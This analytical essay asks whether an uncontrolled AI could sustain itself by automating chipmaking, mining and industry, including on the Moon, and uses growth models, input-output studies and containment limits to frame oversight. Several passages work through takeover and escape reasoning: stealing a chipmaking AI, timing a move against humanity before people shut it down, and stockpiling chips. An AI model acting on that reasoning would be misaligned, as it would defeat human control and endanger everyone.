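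Events since the debate support Cotra on the incentive. Samsung's data platform and its request to toolmakers are attempts to get software to notice what an engineer would notice, and in ASML's pilots with Mistral, AI has diagnosed some faults faster than ASML's own engineers. But such systems learn from what sensors record. An engineer may be able to tell from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail, but that sound isn't in the data unless someone has installed a microphone.

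The Chinese EUV programme supports Lee's argument, because its researchers relied heavily on former ASML staff even though they had real ASML machines to take apart. Cotra's second answer is, in effect, that AI will be much better than those researchers at learning from experiments. That may be true, but AI would still have to wait for the wafers in each experiment to be made.

If Cotra's first answer is right, an untrusted AI might not need to learn chipmaking, because the chipmakers would have trained another AI to do it. The untrusted AI could try to steal that system or pass itself off as a better version. Tacit knowledge protects people only as long as it stays in their heads, and fabs are paying to extract that knowledge.

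### The last 1%

Lee expects specialised machines to take over most of the work in nearly every job and leave a small part for people. For example, a robot bolted to the floor can do the assembly if someone puts a box of parts next to it. Factories may keep that person for a long time because they cost much less than a robot that could replace them. He compares this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago but took far longer than people expected to become reliable enough.

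A fab that automated 99% of its repairs would eventually stop producing chips if nobody did the rest, rather than lose only 1% of its output. If its machines needed 100 repairs or services a day and robots could do 99 of them, one more machine would stop each day and stay stopped. After 100 days, 100 machines would be out of action. In a fab with 1,000 machines, that is only a tenth, but the broken ones would tend to be of the types that are hardest for robots to repair. Once the last machine of a type that every wafer needs had stopped, the fab couldn't finish any chips. Spare machines would only delay this.

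Work that robots can't do can arise anywhere in the supply chain. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't. A small workforce in one place could not cover all of these jobs.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to close the gap. AI first handled easy mental tasks such as chess one at a time, with specialised programs. It then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training on a wide range of material. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. If so, a robot in the example above would keep trying to fix the stopped machines until it learned how.

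A general-purpose robot would also help with a problem that Collier raised. Automating a TSMC fab is worth a lot of money, but a fab depends on thousands of products from businesses that have much less reason to train an AI. If each business needed its own specialised robot, the least profitable ones might not be automated for decades. A general-purpose robot could work in all of them, so developing it would have to be worthwhile only once.

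Lee therefore thinks humanoid robots are the ones to watch. If robotics advances quickly but factories buy few humanoids, he would conclude that people still have a role that is hard to fill. For Cotra, any robot that took over more of the supply chain would count as progress. Spot's 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries meet her standard but are little evidence about Lee's last 1%. The Atlas trials might provide more.

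### How many people does an AI need?

Cotra proposes measuring the whole process by how many humans it takes to sustain the current AI population. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today, but nobody has worked out the number properly. To do so, researchers would have to go through each step of chip and power production and record what people do and what machines do. Repeating this every few years would show how fast the number was falling.

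Any count of the people chipmaking depends on would depend on whom it included. A fab engineer clearly counts. A farmer who feeds the engineer, or a teacher who trained them, is also necessary in the long run, but including everyone like that would bring in much of the world economy. The skill each job requires also matters, because an AI that could talk any healthy adult through the work with a camera and an earpiece would have far more people to choose from than one that needed engineers with twenty years' experience.

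The number of people needed matters because it limits who could keep an AI running against everyone else's wishes. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of defectors or people under threat could be enough. A few thousand people could live in one town or work for one company, and a rich sponsor could pay them all. An AI that needed ten million people, the workforce of a medium-sized country, would probably have to win over or control a government, and people elsewhere would have many chances to notice and interfere.

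Cotra imagines that millions of robots might do nearly all the work, with a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee doesn't find this plausible, because the remaining jobs are scattered across so many places and industries. He guesses that an AI running a society by directing people through earpieces would need tens of millions of them, though he says he doesn't really know. Both figures are informed guesses, too rough to base a policy on. But whether an AI would need thousands or millions of people matters more for containing it than whether the number ever reaches zero, since it could be beyond most people's control long before then.

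### Would an AI have to practise first?

AI Impacts argues that an AI could not safely do without people until it had tested its whole supply chain. It was replying to the idea that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone without warning. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, and it would risk its survival if it killed the people who ran the grid and the fabs before it had shown that it could run them itself. Capable robot hands would not be enough, since even people with capable hands need a lot of training to make a chip.

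Testing would expose the AI, because people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals, which may be very hard. If this is right, people should have a long period in which they can see an AI becoming independent and still have time to act. AI Impacts adds that people might foolishly request the test themselves, for instance by asking an AI to design self-copying space probes.

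Ordinary commercial automation may also test how much of chipmaking can run without people. Samsung plans to evaluate maintenance robots in 2027 and to have highly automated factories by 2030. If it succeeds, it will have publicly tested a large part of the supply chain in order to raise productivity. An untrusted AI would only have to read the results. People would know about the test but would have no reason to be alarmed by it.

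Samsung's tests would leave gaps, because an automated fab still gets its scanners, chemicals and spare parts from outside. Rehearsing the fab and its whole supply chain together, without human help, would look very strange. An AI might instead test each stage separately and hope that they worked together. Its existing chips would last for years, giving it some time to correct mistakes while it learned to make new ones, but an untended power grid would keep running for only days.

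How much risk the AI would accept also depends on the alternative. Suppose it has a 30% chance of keeping itself going if it acts now, without testing first. If it can wait safely until its chance is 90%, it should wait. But if it expects an 80% chance that people will find it and shut it down first, waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 90% = 18% chance, and acting now gives it better odds. AI Impacts considers killing everyone before such tests an unacceptable risk for an AI with long-term goals. That is reasonable if the AI has plenty of time, but the argument is weakest when people are about to catch it.

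## How fast could an automated industry copy itself, chips included?

If robots could do every job in industry, including the repairs that people still do in fabs, factories could build their own workforce. A shortage of people would no longer limit the number of factories, but the time machines take to make more machines would. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy could sustain in a paper that appeared in English in 1945.

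### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy of 300 identical machines that produces only steel and more machines. In a year, each machine can either make 6 tonnes of steel or assemble 3 new machines, each from 4 tonnes of steel. If 200 machines make steel and 100 do assembly, the economy produces 1,200 tonnes of steel in a year, which is exactly enough for 300 new machines, so it doubles in size.

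Any other split is slower. With 150 machines on each job, for example, the economy has 900 tonnes of steel, which is enough for only 225 new machines, and half of the assembly capacity goes unused.

Adding up the work that goes into one new machine gives the same answer. Making the steel takes one machine eight months and assembly takes another four, so a machine can copy itself in a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 30 of the 300 new ones are replacements and annual growth falls to 90%.

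Von Neumann's method works for any number of industries. In modern notation, the economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is a list of how much each industry produces. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a machine. Dx replaces equipment that has worn out. K is the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. People consume nothing. Only one value of g allows every industry to produce something, and that value is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it, like the two-to-one split between steel and assembly.

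### What the American tables give

Using this method on a real economy requires knowing what each industry buys from every other. Governments record this in input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies von Neumann's method to the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover 402 industries. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumed that AI and robots could do all the work but that nothing else about production changed. Under those assumptions, physical output could double about every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would still be well under two years.

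Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details, using 398 of the 402 industries. The next table converts its growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds a complication to the row above. "Emergency" means factories run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance.

| Doubling time in years | Today's working hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
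| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes a month to install and buildings six | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. In the August article, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output.

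Robots have little effect on these figures. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, but most of what a growing economy has to build is not robots. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction is 19.5% of output and machinery 17.1%, while robots are 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. If robots were ten times as expensive and needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time would only lengthen from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

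The assumption about computing may still be too generous. Binder assumes that one server with eight H100s can replace about 130 workers, or 0.06 chips per worker. In 2024, running one copy of a leading model took a few dozen chips. A copy that runs around the clock works about as many hours as four people, so at 30 chips per copy, replacing each worker would take about seven chips, over a hundred times Binder's figure. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one copy can handle many tasks at once and software has improved since 2024. But the true figure could easily fall outside the tenfold range that Binder tested.

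Other assumptions are too cautious. Factories in 2017 had offices, canteens and driver's cabs, which robots don't need, and their owners had bought expensive machines to save on wages. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes some of these costs and lets each industry use older methods that need more labour and less machinery. This shortens the doubling time to four to eight months. Some of the inputs are rough, such as the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built, which are engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI, and aren't based on measurements.

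### A slower start

An economy can't grow at its top speed at first if it has the wrong mix of machines. In the two-industry example, suppose machines cannot change jobs and 290 of the 300 make steel. The other ten can assemble only 30 new machines in the first year, so the economy grows by 10%. If all the new machines do assembly, it grows by 36% in the second year and 97% in the third, when the mix is nearly right.

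The United States would start lopsided in the same way, with machinery making up only 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. Binder modelled the change with a simplified set of 71 industries and found that machinery and metal production could double within months. Electricity would grow the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Its output would double in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots would grow from nearly zero to tens of millions within a few years.

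These times assume a planner who directs investment perfectly from the first day. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity, and the first robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But industry may already have shifted towards robots and data centres by the time AI can do all the work.

Binder also asks what would happen if investors set up a separate automated industry and kept adding to it from the ordinary economy. If the automated part grows at rate g, receives a share s of the ordinary economy's output each year, and needs c dollars of equipment per dollar of yearly output, it matches the ordinary economy after

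t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

years. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investing 13% of output gives about five years, and investing 0.1% gives about twelve. A tiny share is enough because growth compounds. But 0.1% of American output is roughly $30 billion a year, which would be very difficult for an AI to spend in secret.

### Two estimates from Forethought

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made their estimates in 2025, in what they called a rough research note. They expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers, whom it could watch and advise through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

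- *Better workers, about 2×.* The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI could advise everyone else.
- *Better firms, about 3×.* The top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- *More workers, about 2×.* People whose office jobs had gone to AI would take up manual work.

The estimate may count some gains twice, since a top firm probably owes part of its lead to good workers. Binder is much more cautious about what AI management could achieve. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.

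A tenfold increase is particularly hard to believe for chips. Ten times as many chips would take roughly ten times as many wafers, and a technician with an AI adviser can't make a scanner print ten times as fast. AI could get more out of existing fabs by reducing defects and breakdowns, but if 70% of a fab's chips already work, better yield can increase its output of working chips by at most about 43%.

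In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how long the robots would take to double in number. The first compares what manufacturers produce with what they own. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Factories could be faster if they ran day and night under better management, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

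The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the industry couldn't double that fast without building new factories in weeks. Allowing for slower construction raises the doubling time to one to two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year.

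Both methods give results that agree with Binder's, but this isn't independent confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second. Their appendix also concludes with a weaker claim than the main text, putting initial doubling times "on the order of a few years".

### Chips take longer

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. Each involves a different delay:

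| What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new design or process into existing fabs and produce enough chips |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs |

In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the fabs and run them. The new chips run more and better AI, which designs better robots to build more fabs. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last, because it involves the widest range of physical work. They give it about an 80% chance of getting faster over time by itself. They reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and anything the robots learn along the way adds to that.

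An AI cut off from new chips can make full use of only the first loop. It could design a better chip but would need someone's fab to make it.

Long delays limit growth however productive the machines are. If factories produce a fraction a of their own value each year, and new equipment starts work τ years after someone makes it, growth is the value of g that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 and no delay, the industry doubles in about eight months. A two-year delay lengthens the doubling time to 20 months. If the factories become ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to 25 days with no delay, but is still seven or eight months with the two-year delay.

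An engineer at an American Samsung fab expects AI to speed up chipmaking very little. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the engineer imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even if there were also capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects yearly growth in advanced chipmaking capacity to rise only from 14% to about 17 or 18% over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

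The engineer gives three main reasons. A new fab takes two to four years to build. Getting good yields from a leading-edge process has usually taken another year or two of running wafers, finding faults and adjusting the machines. Nobody can simulate the thousands of steps well enough to skip this work. Lithography machines are in short supply because ASML's suppliers need time to expand.

ASML's plans suggest that the 17 or 18% is too low, since the company intends to raise its output by 30% in 2027 without robots doing the work. If AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to over 200 within two years, the engineer would count that as evidence of a mistake. ASML's current plans would take it to about 110 in 2028. So demand alone can make chipmaking grow faster than the engineer expects, though still far slower than doubling every year.

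A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly objected that chips could hold back the growth of everything else. Binder replied that chipmaking is too small a part of the economy's equipment to do that, and that if fabs take a long time to build, the economy can build more of them at once. The commenter doubted that money could solve the problem so easily in such a complex industry.

Binder's answer makes sense if fabs are merely slow and expensive. Suppose each machine in the two-industry example also needs a chip, which takes one machine a tenth of a year to make. Growth then falls from 100% to 91%. But if nobody can make the chip, growth stops when the existing chips run out, however small their share of the cost would have been.

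### A Dutch scanner in an American table

Binder's calculation assumes no foreign trade. American fabs own Dutch lithography machines, though, and the data include these in the fabs' equipment. Binder assigns each type of equipment to the industry that makes that type of product. So when the modeled economy builds a new fab, its own machinery makers supply the lithography machines, using their usual mix of metal, electronics and other inputs. The calculation doesn't account for the mirrors that Zeiss makes for these machines, or the years another firm would need to learn how to make them.

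The figures on how much equipment each industry owns cover only about 70 broad industries, so the cost of a fab is averaged with the rest of electronics, and a chip factory is assigned the same amount of equipment per dollar of output. Binder acknowledged in the comments that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. A later part of the series gives chipmaking its own delays, including 90 days for a wafer to pass through an advanced fab, and assumes that AI could cut this to about a third. These delays only slow chip production, and the analysis still includes machines that the United States can't make.

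Binder ran the same calculation for 18 rich countries and got similar growth rates for most of them, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the American economy. The question of imports remains open, because all the calculations rest on the same assumption about trade.

The assumption causes little error for the world as a whole, because somebody makes every machine a fab needs and the world imports nothing. If governments and companies everywhere let AI run their industry, a doubling time of a year or two is a reasonable estimate after the first few years of rebuilding. In that case nobody would be denying the AI compute. Whether states would hold back such growth is a political question, and Binder doubts they could.

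An AI that has been cut off has no access to the world's industry or trade. Even Binder's model of the transition assumes that existing imports continue.

### How small can the seed be?

In the growth model, any fraction of the economy grows as fast as the whole, because a thousandth of the economy contains a thousandth of every factory. Real factories can't be divided this way. A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion, so a $1 billion seed couldn't include even one, let alone its suppliers.

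The AI also couldn't leave out the industries it didn't want. *The Economy Is a Graph Not a Pipeline*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that almost everything depends on the same long list of basic goods and is within three supply-chain steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. A robot, for example, needs motors, which need copper and magnets, which need mines and refineries that also run on motors.

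Designers of self-copying factories have usually aimed for something much smaller than an economy. Freitas (1981), for example, described a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed, which is lighter than a single EUV scanner (180 tons, by the Samsung engineer's figure).

A small seed might still work if it could import the parts it couldn't make. Its growth would then depend on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that an industry can produce. According to the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, there is no known logical reason why a factory could not reach 100%. But for an industry denied imports, even 99% closure would limit growth in a way that 100% would not, because the industry could not replace the missing 1%.

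Suppose an industry can make 99% of its new machinery by mass and has to import the other 1%. If the people containing it keep imports to 100 tonnes a year, the most it can add in a year is

100 tonnes / 0.01 = 10,000 tonnes.

The limit is the same however large the industry becomes. Starting from 1,000 tonnes of machinery that could otherwise double every year, it would grow like this:

| Year | Machinery with free imports, tonnes | Machinery with 100 tonnes of imports a year, tonnes |
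|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 26,000 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 76,000 |

For the first four years the limit has no effect, because the industry needs less than 100 tonnes of imports a year. After that, growth is linear instead of exponential, and if machines wear out, it eventually stops. If 5% of the machines need replacing each year and the replacements also contain 1% imported parts, the industry cannot grow beyond 200,000 tonnes, because at that size the replacements use up all the imports.

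Making a larger share of its own machinery raises the limit on the industry's growth but does not remove it. If the industry makes 99.9% of its machinery, it can add 100,000 tonnes a year. At one doubling a year, that allows a little over three more years of exponential growth.

Linear growth can still be dangerous. If all 10,000 tonnes were 70-kilogram robots, the industry would gain about 140,000 robots a year. People relying on an import limit would have to base it on how much machinery they could tolerate, and enforce it before the industry grew large enough to do without the imports.

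### Why the missing part would probably be a chip

Steel, concrete and simple motors have long been made in many countries, at many scales and with crude equipment. Advanced chips, by contrast, need some of the purest materials in industry and machines that only one or two firms can build, and a fab is worth building only on a very large scale. A robot industry can't do without chips, because both the robots and the AI that controls them need them.

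Binder let the model use production methods from the American economy at five points from 1947 to 2017. Many of the metals and machines were made with the older methods, but robots and computers had to come from the 2017 economy because the earlier ones couldn't make them. An AI could therefore save equipment by making steel with 1947 methods, but it couldn't do the same for AI processors because no older method exists for making them.

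The 100-tonne limit would not keep out chips. A large processor is a piece of silicon of about 800 square millimetres, less than a millimetre thick, so it weighs roughly 1.5 grams. The limit would let in more than 60 million of them a year, but a single EUV scanner would use up nearly two years' allowance. Tonnage is therefore a better way to control the machines that make chips, while inspectors would have to count the chips themselves to deny them to an industry.

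### Growing on a stockpile

An AI could try to collect chips first and build the fab later. On Binder's figures, a server with eight chips can control about 30 robots working around the clock. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips could then run about 37,000 robots. An industry that began with 1,000 robots could double five times before it ran out of chips.

Building a fab and getting it working well takes about five years, according to the Samsung engineer's estimates of two to four years for construction and one or two for yield. If its industry doubled every year, an AI that had to wait three years for new chips would need a stock 8 times as large as the number its first robots used, and one that had to wait six years would need 64 times as many. It could need fewer by growing more slowly. Binder makes a similar argument about work that robots cannot do. If people still had to do one task in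 twenty, freeing them from the other nineteen would let production grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining task.

This plan depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. If each needs a hundred times Binder's estimate, the same 10,000 chips could run only about 370 robots, fewer than the industry started with. Some of the chips would also fail in the meantime, and the AI would need others for its own research.

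A larger problem is that the five years cover only construction and testing, with the scanners and other tools supplied by somebody else. An AI with no suppliers would have to develop these tools first, and China has been working on lithography machines since 2002 with the help of foreign parts and engineers. With a stock of 660,000 chips, the median estimate of what smugglers took into China through 2025, the 1,000 robots could double about eleven times before the chips ran out. That might allow enough time to develop the tools if AI sped up the work a great deal, but by then there would be more than two million robots, which would be very hard to hide.

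Cruder chips would make the problem easier. Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older types of chip might not be. Google's 28-nanometre processor of 2015 needs nearly four times as much electricity as a modern B200 for the same arithmetic, or about 18 times as much if memory speed is the limit. In Binder's calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing less than doubled the time the economy took to grow. An industry that could make its own 28-nanometre chips might therefore grow more slowly than one with the best chips, but still exponentially.

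The chips can only be so crude. Binder thinks that computing a thousand times as expensive could be a strong drag on growth. An AI could reserve its good chips for thinking and use simple ones to control motors, but even the integrated circuits of the 1980s needed about two dozen exotic, very pure chemicals. An isolated industry would have to build much of a chemical industry before it could make its first chip. To make 28-nanometre chips, it would also need immersion scanners, which only ASML, Nikon and perhaps now Aishengna know how to build.

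## Would mining and manufacturing in space put an AI out of reach?

A self-copying industry would be hard to hide on Earth, but on the Moon it might not need to be hidden, because few people could get there to stop it. NASA's 1980 summer study includes a design for a factory that would start from a single landing and build copies of itself out of lunar soil.

### NASA's lunar factory

As Freitas and Gilbreath describe the plan, a spacecraft would land the 100-ton seed. Robots would spend a year melting soil into paving slabs, putting up a roof of solar cells and unpacking a circular factory 120 metres across. Other robots would then dig up soil for the factory to separate into useful materials. The factory would cast and machine parts, and assemble another 100 tons of machinery a year.

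The group picked both figures as reasonable starting points, then checked that they could work. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some of the chemical equipment was already close to the smallest practical size. The group's estimates for the parts of the factory added up to between 63 and 146 tons.

The study measures growth in working years, each of which takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. If each factory built only its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, or 20 calendar years. If all the factories worked together on each new one, there would be 12,367, because new machines would start contributing sooner, as with continuously compounded interest.

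The group thought importing some parts might be more practical at first than aiming for complete closure. According to earlier studies of manufacturing in space, 90 to 96% closure was achievable. Engineers called the remaining items "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The design allowed about 3 tons for machines that make electronics, but a single EUV scanner weighs 60 times as much.

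The group calculated closure for raw materials. A lunar factory that used only 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. One that used all 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms. In either case, the first 90% would take no more than 14 kilograms of soil. But these figures show only that the soil contains the right elements. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a self-copying factory must also be able to make every component and all the tools that make the components.

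### Starting with less than a factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed starting space industry with machines that cannot copy themselves. The four researchers, all at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, wrote the paper in 2012 for the Journal of Aerospace Engineering and put it online four years later, so its figures are older than the 2016 date suggests.

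Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots. These would build a second generation out of poor alloys, which would make it 2.5 times as heavy as the first and less efficient. Each later generation would be more advanced than the one before. They compare this to going through industrial history from the 1700s to the present, but with engineers on Earth supplying the answers.

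| Generation | What it can make | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metal, ceramics, solar cells | All, inside finished machines |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Complete electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, the simplest electronic components | Complete electronics boxes |
| 3 | Circuit boards, more chemicals | 10%, including all chips |
| 4 | Lithography machines, large chemical plants | 5%, including all chips |
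| 5 | Chips, complete robots | 1% |
| 6 | Everything | None |

The researchers modeled this in a spreadsheet and found the whole process could take about 20 years. With the machines running at full speed, rockets would have to land 41 tonnes in all, and the industry would grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. At half speed, they would have to land only 12 tonnes, because the industry would need fewer imported electronics before it could make its own. But it would grow to only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

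The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The commercial 3D printers of 2012 produced at most 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, less than a third of the speed assumed in the main version of the model. With printers that slow, a generation could take ten years instead of two. The team expected to avoid this by casting many parts in moulds. If the robots took three times as long to assemble things, 83 tonnes would have to come from Earth instead of 41. If the machines had sunlight for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large.

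### Robots and chips in the model

People on Earth would control the first robots remotely. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so an operator would control a simulated robot, and the real one would copy its movements. Later robots would work more and more independently. The team borrowed a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots as capable as lizards by 2020, mice by 2030, monkeys by 2040 and humans by 2050. The lunar industry's robots would need to be only as capable as mice by the time the industry could support itself.

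By 2026 AI was good at abstract reasoning, even though that comes last on Moravec's scale, while robots still couldn't do most of the repairs in a fab. An AI would therefore have little trouble planning a lunar industry but might struggle to assemble it.

Metzger and colleagues wrote that after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That would still be hard, since ASML needs about 5,100 suppliers to build them on Earth. The model also uses a single average assembly time for all machines, which rises from four to eight weeks of one robot's work as the technology advances. A lithography machine would surely take far longer than the average.

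The percentages of electronics in the table are targets the team fed into the model. The team wrote that if the industry missed them, it could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable. So the model estimates how fast a lunar industry would grow if it could make chips, but is not evidence that it could make them.

Even if everything went to plan, the first lunar chips would be made about a decade after the first landing and would fit fewer transistors in the same area than chips from Earth. They would be good enough to control machinery, but running an AI on them would take many more chips and much more power, as it would with chips from an old fab on Earth.

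### What the trip would cost

When Metzger and colleagues wrote, a kilogram of cargo typically cost $10,000 to put into low orbit around Earth. For each kilogram that lands near the Moon's poles, a rocket has to put about four into orbit. The lighter version of the plan would therefore cost

12,000 kg × 4 × $10,000 = $480 million

to launch. SpaceX's launch costs have since fallen to about $1,000 per kilogram, according to an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, relays. At that price, the same launches would cost $48 million.

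| Mass landed on the Moon | Mass in low Earth orbit | Launch cost in 2012 | Launch cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 48 tonnes | $480 million | $48 million |
| 41 tonnes | 164 tonnes | $1.6 billion | $164 million |
| 100 tonnes (the 1980 seed) | 400 tonnes | $4 billion | $400 million |
| 180 tonnes (one EUV scanner) | 720 tonnes | $7.2 billion | $720 million |

Customers may well pay more than SpaceX's own costs. These figures also leave out the landers, the machines and years of wages for the remote operators, which would probably cost far more than the launches. Still, the cost of launching a seed would no longer stop a large company, or an AI with access to a large company's money. The plan is to build chipmaking equipment on the Moon rather than ship it because launching one EUV scanner would cost several times its price of $150 million or more (last row).

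### Making chips from lunar soil

Silicon makes up a fifth of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, but many other elements that chipmakers use are rare there. The next table combines the 1980 study's figures for the soil with its assumption that a plant could extract 93% of each element.

| Element | Share of the soil | Soil needed for 1 kg | Some uses in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 20.4% | 5 kg | Wafers |
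| Phosphorus | 0.066% | 1.6 tonnes | Doping |
| Carbon | 104 parts per million | 10 tonnes | Refining silicon, photoresist |
| Hydrogen | 55 parts per million | 20 tonnes | Purifying silicon, cleaning EUV light sources |
| Copper | 14 parts per million | 75 tonnes | Wiring |
| Boron | 4.8 parts per million | 225 tonnes | Doping |
| Tin | 0.9 parts per million | 1,200 tonnes | EUV light |
| Arsenic | 0.2 parts per million | 5,200 tonnes | Doping |

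Scarcity matters least for the elements used in doping, because a chip contains so little of them. A heavy dose of boron is about 10^16 atoms per square centimetre, or 0.13 milligrams for a 300-millimetre wafer, so one kilogram would supply more than seven million such doses.

Tin is a bigger problem. An EUV machine's light source uses about 90 kilograms of tin droplets a year if it runs nonstop. Without recycling, a lunar fab would have to process 108,000 tonnes of soil a year to supply one machine, or about 12 tonnes an hour. Metzger's first set of machines processes about 20 kilograms an hour. The fab would therefore have to recover nearly all of its tin or import it.

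Carbon and hydrogen are scarce in lunar soil. On Earth, refining a kilogram of silicon takes nearly a kilogram of carbon. Getting that much carbon from lunar soil would take about nine tonnes of it, unless the plant reused its carbon. Metzger and colleagues pointed to the ice near the Moon's poles, which contains a lot of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. But they regarded the ice as a limited supply, and relying on it would tie the industry to the poles.

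Chipmaking requires extremely pure silicon, acids, gases and photoresists, so extracting the elements is only the first step. Like any isolated fab, one on the Moon would need its own chemical industry.

The Moon has a natural vacuum, which EUV scanners and many of the machines that deposit films, etch or implant ions need. But vacuum pumps are among the easier things for a fab to get, and the machines would still need sealed chambers to hold their gases and keep out lunar dust. Photoresist, which is applied as a liquid, and the film of water in an immersion scanner would quickly evaporate in a vacuum, so parts of the fab would need pressurised rooms. Metzger's model includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for building dust-free laboratories.

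Sunlight is also free, though a fab that ran for months at a time would need to store power for the night. Both advantages are most useful for making solar cells, which are thin layers of material with no fine pattern. That is why Metzger's industry can make solar cells from the first generation but chips only in the fifth. The Moon has no similar advantage for making the optics, since someone would still have to polish and measure mirrors as smooth as Zeiss's.

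### Data centres in orbit

Sending finished chips into space is much easier than making them there, and several companies have started or plan to. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its TPUs, the same kind of chip it uses in its data centres on Earth. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the satellite, a joint project with the Earth-imaging company Planet, shared a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket with other customers' cargo. Fans can't cool anything in a vacuum, so the satellite has to radiate its heat away. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes before they have to stop to cool down.

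On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission, the American agency that licenses radio use by satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres in size (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040 (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). Elon Musk says the first could launch as early as the third quarter of 2027. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied to launch 51,600 satellites of its own, and the start-up Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026.

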